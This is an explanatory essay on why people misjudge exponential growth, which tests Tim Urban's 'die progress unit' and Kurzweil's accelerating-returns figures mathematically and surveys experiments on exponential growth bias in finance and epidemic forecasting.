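# Why people misjudge exponential technological progress, and the "die progress unit" as a measure of it

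## Four shapes of growth and three ways to extrapolate

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so the quantity doubles at equal intervals. People who judge such growth by intuition tend to underestimate it, a tendency that psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias. The bias matters for technology forecasts because forecasters usually extrapolate from the past. Two people who agree on every past figure can still make very different forecasts if they extrapolate in different ways.

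In his essay *The AI Revolution*, the blogger Tim Urban (2015) asked how far into the future a person would have to travel to die of shock at what they saw. He called that distance a "die progress unit", or DPU. He argued that DPUs have grown shorter over history, and that people fail to expect the next one because they think of progress as a straight line.

This argument contains three claims, and each could be true while the others are false. The first is that people underestimate exponential growth, and the second is that technological progress is exponential or faster. The DPU also needs a third, that a person's shock can show how much progress has taken place. If technology advanced in a straight line, people might still misjudge compound interest, but their straight-line forecasts of technology would be right. Progress might also be exponential while shock was a poor measure of it.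 A little mathematics helps to keep the claims apart.

### Four shapes

The easiest way to tell the common shapes of growth apart is to watch how the percentage growth rate changes as the quantity grows.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so the percentage increase shrinks as the total grows. If a tap adds 10 litres a minute to a tank, the water grows by 10% a minute when the tank contains 100 litres and by 1% a minute when it contains 1,000.

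Some economists think productivity grows linearly. They usually measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output not explained by the amounts of capital and labour in use. *Is growth linear not exponential*, an explainer for non-economists, describes TFP as roughly a technology multiplier on those two inputs. Growth theorists normally assume that TFP grows exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that it grew linearly across countries and periods, with the size of the yearly increase changing in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the two models on United States data with a Bayesian method, which starts from a stated degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. The data favoured the linear model even when the starting belief in it was low.

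If this is right, it counts against the claim that technology grows exponentially, though how strongly is open to dispute. A comment in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* reports a critique of the 2022 paper. According to the critique, exponentials fit better over longer periods in a fair comparison, and the straight line's advantage in recent data has more to do with how the errors are modeled than with growth itself. This is a second-hand report about the earlier paper, so it does little to weaken the newer result for the United States. The long run is less settled, because a series of straight segments, if each is steeper than the last, looks much like an accelerating curve over a long enough period. TFP is also a residual in growth accounting, and it could rise linearly while particular technologies followed a different pattern.

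Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period. A quantity that starts at x₀ and grows by a fraction g per period reaches, after t periods,

x(t) = x₀ × (1 + g)^t.

Computing supplies the standard technological example. Urban passes on a comparison by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose phone cost a millionth as much as the computer he had used at MIT 40 years earlier and was a thousand times as powerful. Computing power per dollar had therefore risen about a billionfold, which is 30 doublings in 40 years, or one every 16 months. (Two endpoints cannot show that the doublings came at an even pace, only what the average pace was.)

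People often use "exponential" to mean "fast". Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, count this among three popular misconceptions. But a savings account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double. Another misconception is that growth without an upper limit must be exponential, but linear growth also passes every limit eventually. The third is that growth must be either linear or exponential, but the last two shapes are neither.

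In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the level. The classic case is world population, as Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, described it. They reasoned that in most species crowding slows growth, because the animals compete for food and space, but that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They made the growth rate increase with the number of people and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. With a slight rounding of one exponent, the formula they arrived at is

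population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until late 2026).

The population doubles each time the number of years left before the final date halves, so each doubling takes roughly half of the remaining time. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the doubling time was about 30 years in 1960, and by the formula it should have shrunk to five years by 2016 and to six months by the end of 2025. Because infinitely many doublings fit into a finite stretch of time, the curve reaches infinity on a specific date, which no exponential does, however steep. The fit put the date at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and the title of von Foerster's paper gave it as Friday, 13 November 2026, his birthday.

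The curve matched two thousand years of estimates to within about 7%. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that its projections stayed relatively accurate until around 1993. For the start of 2026, however, the formula gives about 200 billion people, and the real number is a little over 8 billion. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the paper considers smaller families. It closes with a hypothetical control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population constant by cutting the average family to a little above two children.

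S-shaped growth starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve, in which the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the room below the ceiling the quantity has used up:

growth rate = starting rate × (1 − level ÷ ceiling).

With a ceiling of 1,000, a quantity at 10 still grows at 99% of its starting rate. At 500 it grows at half that rate, and at 900 at a tenth. Von Foerster and colleagues mention fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes as populations that fit the curve reasonably well. Among technologies, the share of households with a telephone has a ceiling of 100%. In Kurzweil's account, which Urban adopts, each new technological paradigm goes through its own S-curve, and overall progress keeps rising because new paradigms follow old ones.

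### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

Percentages are a poor guide to exponential growth. It is hard to feel the difference between 9% a day and 26% a day, and much easier to feel the difference between doubling every eight days and doubling every three. To convert one into the other, look for the number of periods T after which the quantity has doubled, so that (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

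T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so that 9% is 0.09. At 9% this comes to 0.693 ÷ 0.0862, or about 8. For a quick estimate Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72: divide 72 by the percentage. The rule also gives 8 for 9%, and for 2% it gives 36 where the exact answer is 35. At high rates it drifts somewhat (2.8 for 26%, against 3.0).

The two daily rates come from a hypothetical epidemic that Schonger and Sele used in an experiment. It starts with 974 cases and after 30 days reaches 12,923 at 9% daily growth or 999,253 at 26%. The higher rate is almost three times the lower one, but it leads to 77 times as many cases. This is because cases double fewer than four times in 30 days at the lower rate and ten times at the higher one, and ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024.

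On an ordinary chart of that epidemic the slower curve would lie almost flat along the bottom. A logarithmic chart deals with this by changing what a vertical distance means. On an ordinary chart equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic chart equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth has the same ratio in every period, so it climbs by the same distance in every period, which makes a straight line. The algebra is short. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives

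log x(t) = log x₀ + t × log(1 + g),

and this is the equation of a straight line with slope log(1 + g). A faster exponential is a steeper line.

The other shapes bend on such a chart, and the direction of the bend helps to identify them.

| Shape | Percentage growth rate as the level rises | Doubling time | On a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | falls | lengthens | rises ever less steeply |
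| Exponential | stays constant | stays constant | straight line |
| Hyperbolic | rises | shrinks towards zero | bends upwards until vertical |
| S-shaped | falls to zero at the ceiling | lengthens, until no doubling is left | nearly straight, then flat |

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is decent evidence of exponential growth over the period it covers if that period includes several doublings, because a short enough piece of any smooth curve looks straight. Logarithmic charts also make large misses look small. A forecast of 64 when the actual value is 32 looks as far off as a forecast of 2 when the actual value is 1.

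### One history, three forecasts

A quantity that doubles every 10 years grows from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 over 30 years. Where will it be in another 30 years? The essay that Gizmodo republished describes three ways to answer such a question, without using numbers.

According to Urban, most people look at how much changed in the last 30 years and expect about the same amount of change in the next 30. The quantity grew by 7, so they forecast 8 + 7 = 15.

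Someone "more clever about it", as he puts it, notices that things are moving faster now than they were 30 years ago and assumes today's pace will continue. The present slope of the curve is 8 × ln 2 ÷ 10, or about 0.55 a year, which adds about 16.6 over 30 years and gives a forecast of about 24.6. The forecast is 20 if one measures today's pace by the gain over the last decade, which was 4.

Urban advises thinking exponentially, which here means assuming the growth rate stays constant. Three more doublings would then take the quantity from 8 to 64.

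Adding the past gain does so badly because exponential growth adds more in each decade than in the one before. More than half of the gain of 7 came in the last decade, and the next decade alone will bring 8. The method can never double a quantity that was above zero at the start of the period, whatever the growth rate, because such a quantity has gained less than its present level. Continuing today's slope has no such limit, but it too falls further behind with each doubling. Every forecast in the table starts from 8, and the past gain covers the same number of years as the forecast.

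| Method | 10 years ahead | 30 years ahead | 100 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the past gain | 12 | 15 | just under 16 |
| Continue today's slope | 13.5 | 24.6 | 63.5 |
| Continue the growth rate | 16 | 64 | 8,192 |

Over a single doubling, the three forecasts are close enough that a person who extrapolates linearly will rarely make a serious error. Over ten doublings, the lowest and highest forecasts differ by a factor of more than 500. The gap depends on how many doublings the forecast spans, so 30 years is a short horizon for something that doubles every 35 years but a very long one for computing power at Kurzweil's doubling time of 16 months.

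Continuing the growth rate is the most accurate method here because the example assumes a quantity that keeps doubling. A real forecaster has only past data. If those data are just two readings, 1 and then 8 thirty years later, a straight line through them reaches 15 after another 30 years, and an exponential reaches 64. A hyperbola of von Foerster's kind goes to infinity a little over four years after the second reading. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 16 is halfway up at 8, and because its upper half mirrors its lower half, it reaches 15, the same figure as the straight line. Readings from the years in between would distinguish the straight line and the hyperbola from the other curves fairly quickly. The exponential and the logistic curve would be harder to tell apart, since they stand at 2 and about 2.3 after 10 years, and at 4 and about 4.6 after 20.

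## The die progress unit and the growth it implies

Urban published the essay on his blog, Wait But Why, on 22 January 2015, and Gizmodo republished it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has since recorded it for its audio series of course readings. The die progress unit comes from a chain of time-travel stories near the beginning of the essay.

Urban imagines using a time machine to bring a man from 1750 to 2015. The man watches cars race by on a highway, talks to people who were across the ocean that morning, and hears a concert played 50 years earlier, all before anyone shows him the internet. Urban thinks "mind-blowing" is too weak a word for the experience, and that the man might actually die.

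The man of 1750 then wants to do the same. He goes back about the same distance, to 1500, and brings a visitor to his own time. The visitor learns startling things about space and physics and has to redraw his map of the world, but he survives, because everyday life in 1750 is not so different from what he knows. To kill a visitor, the man has to go back much further, perhaps to about 12,000 BC, before the first agricultural revolution. A hunter-gatherer from that time would probably die when faced with empires, towering churches and ocean-crossing ships. If the hunter-gatherer then brings someone from 24,000 BC to 12,000 BC, that visitor finds nothing remarkable. The hunter-gatherer has to go back over 100,000 years, to someone who has never seen fire or heard language.

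Each trip that ends in a death is one DPU long.

| Trip | Length | Compared with the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| Before fire and language to 12,000 BC | over 100,000 years | over 7 times as long |
| 12,000 BC to 1750 | about 13,750 years | 52 times as long |
| 1750 to 2015 | 265 years | |

(Urban writes "about 12,000 years" for the middle trip, which is shorter than his own dates make it. With his rounder number the 52 becomes 45.)

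Urban later told the story at the Wharton School with famous people as the time travellers. George Washington is brought forward from 1750 and then fetches Leonardo da Vinci from about 1500. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal, Urban had "a hard time thinking da Vinci would die", and he concluded from the shrinking units that "we're living in a not-very-normal time". Leonardo is a slightly unrepresentative example, since he was presumably harder to astonish than most people of 1500.

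Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation in business administration, used a similar thought experiment. A woman of the 1700s travels on foot and heats her home with fire. If she goes back 3,000 years, she finds people doing the same and is not surprised. If she goes forward 300 years, she finds running water, telephones, jet aircraft and skyscrapers. Meikle attributes the difference to exponential technological progress. His story makes a weaker claim than Urban's.

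### Three reasons for doubt

Urban expects his readers to dismiss the idea that the world might be unrecognisable in 35 years, and he gives three reasons why.

People think about history in straight lines. The man of 1750 does this when he goes back to 1500 and expects the same number of years to produce the same shock. Urban took the idea from Ray Kurzweil, who called it the "intuitive linear view" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and considered it the most important mistake that forecasters make. Urban thinks that most people expect the next period to bring as much progress as the last one, and that only the cleverer ones extrapolate from the current rate. Kurzweil, however, thinks that everyone extrapolates from the current rate by instinct, because recent experience dominates people's memories and a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight.

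Recent history can also mislead, because progress comes in S-curves and the last few years may have been unusually fast or slow. Urban thought that 1995 to 2007 had been a growth spurt, with the spread of the internet, social networks and smartphones, and that 2008 to 2015 had been quieter. Someone who judged the pace of progress by the quieter years would guess too low, but someone who judged it by the growth spurt would guess too high. The argument therefore explains why people misjudge the pace, but not why they should underestimate it.

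Finally, experience makes people "stubborn old men about the future". If Urban tells them that they may live to 150 or 250, they reply that everybody dies. He answers that nobody had flown in an aeroplane before the aeroplane was invented either. His example rebuts the claim that unprecedented things never happen, but it doesn't help predict which ones will.

All three reasons explain why people might reject a forecast of large changes, whether it was true or false, so they don't support expecting such changes. The essay's case for expecting them rests on the historical pattern of shrinking die progress units.

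### What the lengths imply

Urban does not work out what kind of growth would shrink the units this much, so the calculations below are not from his essay, though they use his dates. They assume that technology has a single level that rises over time, and that the same advance is fatal to every traveller. Both are large assumptions. The second is also ambiguous, because "the same advance" could mean a rise by a fixed ratio, such as tenfold, or by a fixed amount.

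Suppose shock needs a fixed ratio K. If the level grows by a fraction g each year, a unit lasts T years, where (1 + g)^T = K, so

T = ln K ÷ ln(1 + g).

The formula does not include the date, so at a constant growth rate every DPU has the same length, just as every doubling does. If DPUs get shorter, the growth rate must have risen by the same factor. With K = 10, for instance, Urban's three trips correspond to average growth of at most 0.0023% a year, then 0.017%, then 0.87%. The visitor from 1500 travelled nearly as many years as the one who went from 1750 to 2015. At a constant growth rate his trip should have been nearly as shocking, but Urban thinks it was far less so.

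Now suppose shock needs a fixed amount of advance, D. A traveller who starts when the level is L has to wait until it reaches L + D, which takes

T = ln(1 + D ÷ L) ÷ ln(1 + g).

(For small growth rates, ln(1 + g) is approximately g.) Here the units do get shorter at a constant growth rate, because L keeps rising and the same D becomes a smaller fraction of it. People probably mean this when they say that exponential growth explains the pattern.

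It does explain Meikle's version. Under this rule, a woman who goes back in time can lose at most L, however far she goes. If she goes forward, she gains more than L once the level has more than doubled. So for any technology that doubles at least once in 300 years, going 300 years forward is a bigger change than going 3,000 years back.

Urban's version asks for more, because his hunter-gatherer dies too. By 12,000 BC one whole DPU had already gone by, so the level was at least D. Take the most favourable case, in which it was exactly D. During the second unit the level then rose from D to 2D, which is a doubling, and during the third it rose from 2D to 3D, which is an increase of half. The second unit is longer than the third by a factor of

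ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 = 0.693 ÷ 0.405 = 1.71.

If the level was above D in 12,000 BC, the factor is smaller still. In Urban's series it is about 52. (The first unit is no test on this rule. The level at its start could have been close to zero, in which case the unit could be as long as one likes.)

The date of 12,000 BC is a guess, and Urban puts a "maybe" in front of it. He tries out two visitors to 1750, one from 1500 and one from 12,000 BC, and the true limit could lie anywhere between them. But the conclusion requires only that a person from about 1297 could visit 1750 and live, since 1.71 × 265 is 453. Anyone who accepts the rest of the story will probably grant that. The 265 years could also be too long, since Urban does not ask whether a man from 1850 would survive 2015, but a shorter third unit would only widen the gap.

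| If the level of technology grows | and shock needs a fixed ratio, units | and shock needs a fixed amount, units |
|---|---|---|
| linearly | lengthen | stay equal |
| exponentially | stay equal | shorten slowly |
| at a rising percentage rate | shorten | shorten faster |

So on either rule, Urban's series is possible only if the growth rate has risen. This is slightly awkward for him, because he advises readers to think exponentially. A reader who took that advice literally, and held the average growth rate since 1750 constant, would expect the next DPU to last 265 years on the ratio rule and at least 188 on the amount rule. Urban suggests that it "might only take a couple decades".

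Getting a figure that small requires extrapolating the shrinking of the units as well, and there are only two past ratios to extrapolate from. If the next unit is shorter than the last by a factor of 52, it lasts 5 years, so the world of 2020 would be enough to make someone from 2015 die of shock. If the factor is 7.3, as between the first two units, it lasts 36 years and ends in 2051. The geometric mean of the two factors gives just under 14 years, which is close to what Urban suggests, but I don't think two factors this far apart establish a trend.

 

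The first ratio is also only a minimum, because Urban writes "over 100,000 years". If the first unit had lasted about 713,000 years, both factors would be 52, and the forecast would be 5 years. If either factor is repeated forever, the units become so short that infinitely many of them fit in before 2020 or 2057, depending on the factor. The population in von Foerster's formula similarly reaches infinity on a date in 2026.

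### Kurzweil's twentieth centuries

Urban's "couple decades" rests on figures from Kurzweil, who set out the reasoning behind them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil argues that people use the best methods of one stage to create the methods of the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself rises. He calls the combination "double" exponential growth. He also applies the law to biological evolution, and regards technology as a continuation of evolution. His best evidence for a rising growth rate comes from computing, where by his count speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

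For technology as a whole, Kurzweil assumes more simply that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and from this he gets the comparisons that Urban repeats. In the 2005 book, he wrote that the achievements of the twentieth century were equivalent to about 20 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. People would make another 20 years of progress by 2014, and another 20 in the seven years after that. The twenty-first century as a whole would see roughly 20,000 years of progress, or 1,000 times as much as the twentieth. He gave the same figures in The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006).

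The factor of 1,000 follows solely from the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The rate doubles ten times in a century, and 2^10 is 1,024. Each year therefore brings 1,024 times as much progress as the year a century earlier, and each century brings 1,024 times as much as the one before.

The other two totals come out the same way. Set the rate at 1 for the 1990s, a half for the 1980s, a quarter for the 1970s and so on, and the twentieth century adds up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or almost exactly 20 years. Continue with 2 for the 2000s, 4 for the 2010s and eventually 1,024 for the 2090s, and the twenty-first century adds up to 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, the totals are about 14.4 and 14,800 years, and their ratio is still 1,024. None of these figures is therefore separate evidence that progress is speeding up. (The 2001 essay put the twentieth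 century at 25 years, which may be why it has "almost a thousand times". Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, kept the 25.)

Kurzweil also used the doubling to correct other people's forecasts. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil treated this as a hundred years of work at the current rate and converted it into 25 calendar years. The conversion is right only if the laureate had assumed a constant pace, because any acceleration he had already allowed for would be counted twice.

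One critic, the historian Michael Bess, tried to show that the figures lead to absurdities, but his calculation assumes faster acceleration than Kurzweil does. *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of Bess's books, continues the series of 14 years and 7 years by repeated halving. The fifteenth term is about eight hours, so all the technological change of the twentieth century would happen in a working day, roughly 27 years after the start. Under Kurzweil's assumption that the rate doubles smoothly every decade, successive portions of 20 years' progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years, so only the first step is close to a halving. The fifteenth portion takes about eleven months, in the 2040s, which is still an extraordinary forecast. Bess's broader objection, that every real exponential process eventually exhausts or disrupts itself, does not depend on the series.

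*How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, instead objects by applying the doubling to the past. A doubling every ten years means growth of about 7% a year. Each doubling adds as much as everything before it, so people would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. The post argues that this can't be right on any reasonable definition of progress. Kurzweil can partly answer this, because he says the acceleration has itself been increasing, so the ten-year doubling need not hold for the distant past. That answer helps less with the twentieth century, because his total of 20 years depends on a doubling in every decade.

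Much of the trouble comes from the word "rate". When Kurzweil counts years of progress at the rate of 2000, he means an amount of progress per year. If that amount doubles every decade, progress grows exponentially at a constant 7% a year. A columnist in TCS Daily (2005) took the rate to be the percentage growth of productivity, and projected that it would double from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 to 7% in the next decade and 14% in the one after. Average income in the United States would then rise from $35,000 to over $250,000 by 2025. This is a much faster kind of growth, because the percentage itself doubles. An advantage of the columnist's reading is that economists measure productivity, whereas nobody has a way to measure "progress".

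Kurzweil offers a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, as a measurement of progress in general. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic axes, and the points lie close to a straight line. At both ends of the line, the time to the next event is roughly half the time since the event: two billion years out of about four billion for the origin of life, and 14 years out of not quite 30 for the personal computer. If that pattern held exactly, infinitely many milestones would fall just before the date Kurzweil drew the chart, and redrawing it later would move the cluster to the new date. A reply in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), apparently by Kurzweil himself, concedes part of this, saying that the chart is meant to show that change accelerated in the past and that extending the line is not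 valid.

Even the past acceleration is open to doubt, because people remember recent events in more detail than old ones. A list with fewer old events will show acceleration even if there was none. Kurzweil answers that fifteen lists, from sources as varied as Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, show the same trend. This makes it unlikely that he picked his events to suit the law. But all fifteen compilers looked back from roughly the same present, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias toward recent events.

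Urban's travellers can serve as one more check on the ten-year doubling. If a fatal shock requires progress to multiply by a fixed ratio, every DPU is equally long, and the next one after 2015 takes another 265 years. If it requires a fixed amount of progress, the next DPU takes ten years, because the world makes as much progress between 2015 and 2025 as it made between 1750 and 2015. Ten years is at least fairly close to Urban's couple of decades. But progress would have doubled 26.5 times between 1750 and 2015, so everything people had achieved by 1750 would amount to about one part in 95 million of what they had achieved by 2015. The hunter-gatherer who arrived in 1750 would therefore have seen almost no progress and would not have died of shock.

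## How people extrapolate exponential growth in experiments

When Urban wrote that people extrapolate in straight lines, psychologists had been testing the idea for 40 years. In a typical experiment, participants learn how a quantity has grown and guess its value at a later date. The researchers may state the growth rate, list past values or draw a chart. They usually forbid calculators because they want to study intuition, not arithmetic. If the quantity follows a formula, they can compare each guess with the right answer. Some count how many people guess too low, and others divide each guess by the right answer. Researchers can also measure a person's bias by finding a mistaken rule that would produce that person's guesses.

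### The early experiments

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, an early paper on the subject, gives an example of such a series. An index stands at 3 in 1971 and at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. The best prediction for 1980 is 22,026, because the index grows by a factor of about 2.7 every year and has five more years to go. Many readers will find that hard to believe. They will have less trouble with the same growth turned upside down, as an index that falls from 22,026 in 1971 to 403 in 1975 and should reach 3 by 1980. (Square miles per person is an upside-down measure of this kind, and so is the amount of petrol that a dollar buys.)

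Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiments in 1975. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, their participants extrapolated as if the quantity kept multiplying by a constant factor, but one that was much too small. If the true factor per step is e^b, the participants' factor was

α × e^(βb),

where α was 1 or a little more and β was typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a participant would expect the index above to grow by 22% a year after 1975 instead of 172%. They would put it at about 400 in 1980, which is less than 2% of the right answer.

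Someone extrapolating in a straight line could make a similar guess. Adding the average yearly gain since 1971 gives 329, and adding the latest yearly gain gives 613. So a single guess of 400 is not enough to tell whether a person multiplied by too small a factor or added a fixed amount.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and points out that researchers cite it more and more. He treats it as a reminder that even experienced, well-meaning researchers underestimate exponential dynamics, and he asks others to check the work they cite instead of repeating its errors for decades. His title suggests that the study may have reached a correct conclusion by a faulty method, which is plausible because the conclusion no longer depends on that study. Most of the researchers below cite Wagenaar and Sagaria, but they collected their own data,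 and many of their questions have answers that anyone can check with a calculator. The value of β is less trustworthy because it comes from the 1975 study itself.

### Two formulas for the bias

Economists took an interest in the bias because compound interest is exponential growth. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households borrow more and save less. In their model, a person uses the right growth rate but too small an exponent. If θ is the share of the exponent that the person leaves out, then

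perceived value = x₀ × (1 + g)^((1 − θ)t).

This is Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, as Schonger and Sele write it, with α set to 1 and β equal to 1 − θ.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, use a formula in which the person compounds only part of the growth rate. A share α of the rate produces growth on growth, and the rest adds the same amount in every period. (Their α has nothing to do with the earlier one.) At a constant growth rate,

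perceived value = x₀ × [(1 + αg)^t + (1 − α)gt].

At α = 1 the person sees exponential growth correctly, and at α = 0 they see a straight line.

A quantity that grows 10% a year for 40 years multiplies by 1.1^40, or 45.3. Simple growth would multiply it by 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Someone with θ = 0.5 expects a factor of 1.1^20, or 6.7. Someone with α = 0.5 expects 1.05^40 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 7.0 + 2 = 9.0.

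Schonger and Sele describe Levy and Tasoff's model as a weighted average of exponential and linear growth. Schonger and Sele's version matches the original when growth is treated as fully linear or fully exponential, but gives very different answers in between.

| Growth factor expected after 40 years at 10% | No bias | Halfway | Full bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stango and Zinman: smaller exponent | 45.3 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
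| Levy and Tasoff: part of the rate compounds | 45.3 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Weighted average, as in Schonger and Sele | 45.3 | 25.1 | 5.0 |

Only the last two rows can describe a person who extrapolates in a straight line. In Stango and Zinman's formula, full bias means expecting no growth. At 10% annual growth, a θ of 0.58 matches simple growth over 40 years, but matching it over 10 years takes a θ of 0.27, so no fixed θ describes a straight line. Under this formula, a biased person also misjudges the first year, before anything has compounded, and with a θ of 0.5 expects 4.9% growth instead of 10%. Levy and Tasoff's formula gives the right answer for the first year at any α.

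Levy and Tasoff estimated α for 48 students at the Claremont Colleges in California, who answered 32 questions about the growth of two assets. The average was 0.65, where 1 means no bias. Someone with that α expects an asset growing at 10% a year to multiply by 13.8 over 40 years, when it actually multiplies by 45.3. In some of the questions, underestimating compounding should make answers too high, because people will overestimate how much has to go into a fast-growing asset to match a slow-growing one. The median answer was about 29% too low where the bias predicts low answers and about 21% too high where it predicts high ones, so a reluctance to give big numbers can't fully explain the errors.

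### Straight lines, or curves that bend too little

McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019), in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions*, asked 77 members of the Irish public what €1,000 would grow to at 5% a year. A production company had recruited them for a television programme about personal finance, so they were probably more interested in money than most people. The correct answer for five years is €1,276, and the median guess was €1,250, which is what simple interest gives. The correct answer for 20 years is €2,653, and the median guess was 84% of that, or about €2,230. McGowan and colleagues interpret this as the simple-interest answer too, but simple interest gives €2,000, which is 75% of the correct answer. A quarter of the participants guessed roughly that amount or less. If the reported median is right, the typical participant allowed for some compounding but not enough.

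Saving a fixed sum every year made the problem much harder. A fund that receives €1,000 a year holds €126,840 after 40 years, but the median guess was 34% of that, or about €43,000. The contributions alone come to €40,000. Some of the error came from failing to add up the payments, which is separate from misjudging exponential growth.

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a hypothetical epidemic, excluding students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the study in late March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and most of its shops because of the pandemic. They told one group of 116 students that 974 people had the disease and that the number grew by 26% a day, then asked how many would have it after 30 days. Of those who answered, 90% guessed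 too low. The median guess was 15,000, while the correct answer is about a million.

That guess is far off, but it is still higher than linear growth would give. Adding 26% of the initial number of cases each day would lead to about 8,600 cases. The same holds at 9% a day, where the median guess was 5,000. Linear growth would give 3,600 cases, and the right answer is about 13,000.

Neither formula fits both medians with one fixed degree of bias. θ has to rise from 0.37 at the lower growth rate to 0.61 at the higher one, and Levy and Tasoff's α has to fall from 0.51 to 0.31. The same people answered both questions, so their bias must have grown with the growth rate or with the number of doublings ahead. Both questions covered 30 days, so the one with the higher growth rate also had more doublings, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

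*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) tested more directly whether people extrapolate in a straight line. Its 334 participants came from 43 countries and took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw three weeks of real coronavirus case counts from Germany, the United States, France or Spain, without the country's name, and forecast the next two weeks. A forecast within 5% of the real number could earn a bonus.

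| Average across the four countries | Actual, week 4 | Median forecast, week 4 | Actual, week 5 | Median forecast, week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early phase of the outbreak | 1,540 | 521 | 9,189 | 1,081 |
| Later phase | 17,450 | 9,500 | 55,934 | 18,000 |

If growth were linear, the rise from week 4 to week 5 would equal the rise from week 3 to week 4. In the early phase, the median forecaster predicted that the second rise would be about twice as large as the first, but it was actually about six times as large. Banerjee and colleagues compared the forecasts with two straight lines, one fitted to all three known weeks and one continued from the last known week. The forecasts matched neither line, but they were closer to the fitted line than to the real numbers. Banerjee and colleagues measured the bias by subtracting the logarithm of the forecast from the logarithm of the real number,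 then dividing by the real growth in logarithms since week 3. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of no growth after week 3 scores 1. The median score was 0.42 for week 4 and 0.46 for week 5.

Only part of that shortfall is a failure of intuition. The figures counted confirmed cases, which depend on how much a country tests, and nobody could have known from three figures that the count would jump sixfold in the next weeks. In Schonger and Sele's questions, by contrast, participants had all the information they needed to answer.

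Fetzer and colleagues, whose experiment Banerjee and colleagues discuss, found that a straight line did describe the median participant well. They told participants about an invented disease in which each newly infected person infects two others the next day, and asked for the total number infected after 5, 10 and 20 days. Their participants had to turn a rule into numbers, whereas Banerjee's participants saw numbers that were visibly growing faster and faster.

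Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans about the recent past instead of the future. Participants guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they understated the growth over those days by 45.7%. This error about growth does not necessarily mean that people thought the outbreak was small.

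Guessing past totals also tests memory. Someone with only a vague idea of them would draw too flat a line even if they understood exponential growth. Conservatives drew flatter lines than liberals, which suggests that what people had heard or wanted to believe also affected their answers.

"People think linearly" fairly describes some people but only roughly describes the rest. Levy and Tasoff classify 16% of their students as fully biased, meaning that they treat compound growth as simple growth, and report 33% for representative samples of Americans. Most of the others know that growth accelerates but underestimate how much. This fits Urban's "more clever" forecaster slightly better than his straight-line one, although the "more clever" forecaster also ends up adding a constant amount.

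### Doubling times, steps and charts

Doubling times should be easier to grasp than percentages, and Schonger and Sele tested this by telling another group of students that the number of cases doubled every three days. The median guess for day 30 rose from 15,000 to 256,000. (A thousand cases doubled eight times is 256,000, so the typical student may have lost two of the ten doublings along the way.)

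They also turned the question round for two further groups, and asked how long it would take to reach a million cases.

| | Growth given as 26% a day | Growth given as doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Median guess of cases after 30 days (truth: about 1,000,000) | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Share who underestimated the growth | 90% | 67% |
| Median guess of days until 1,000,000 cases (truth: 30) | 30 | 30 |
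| Share who underestimated the growth | 42% | 21% |

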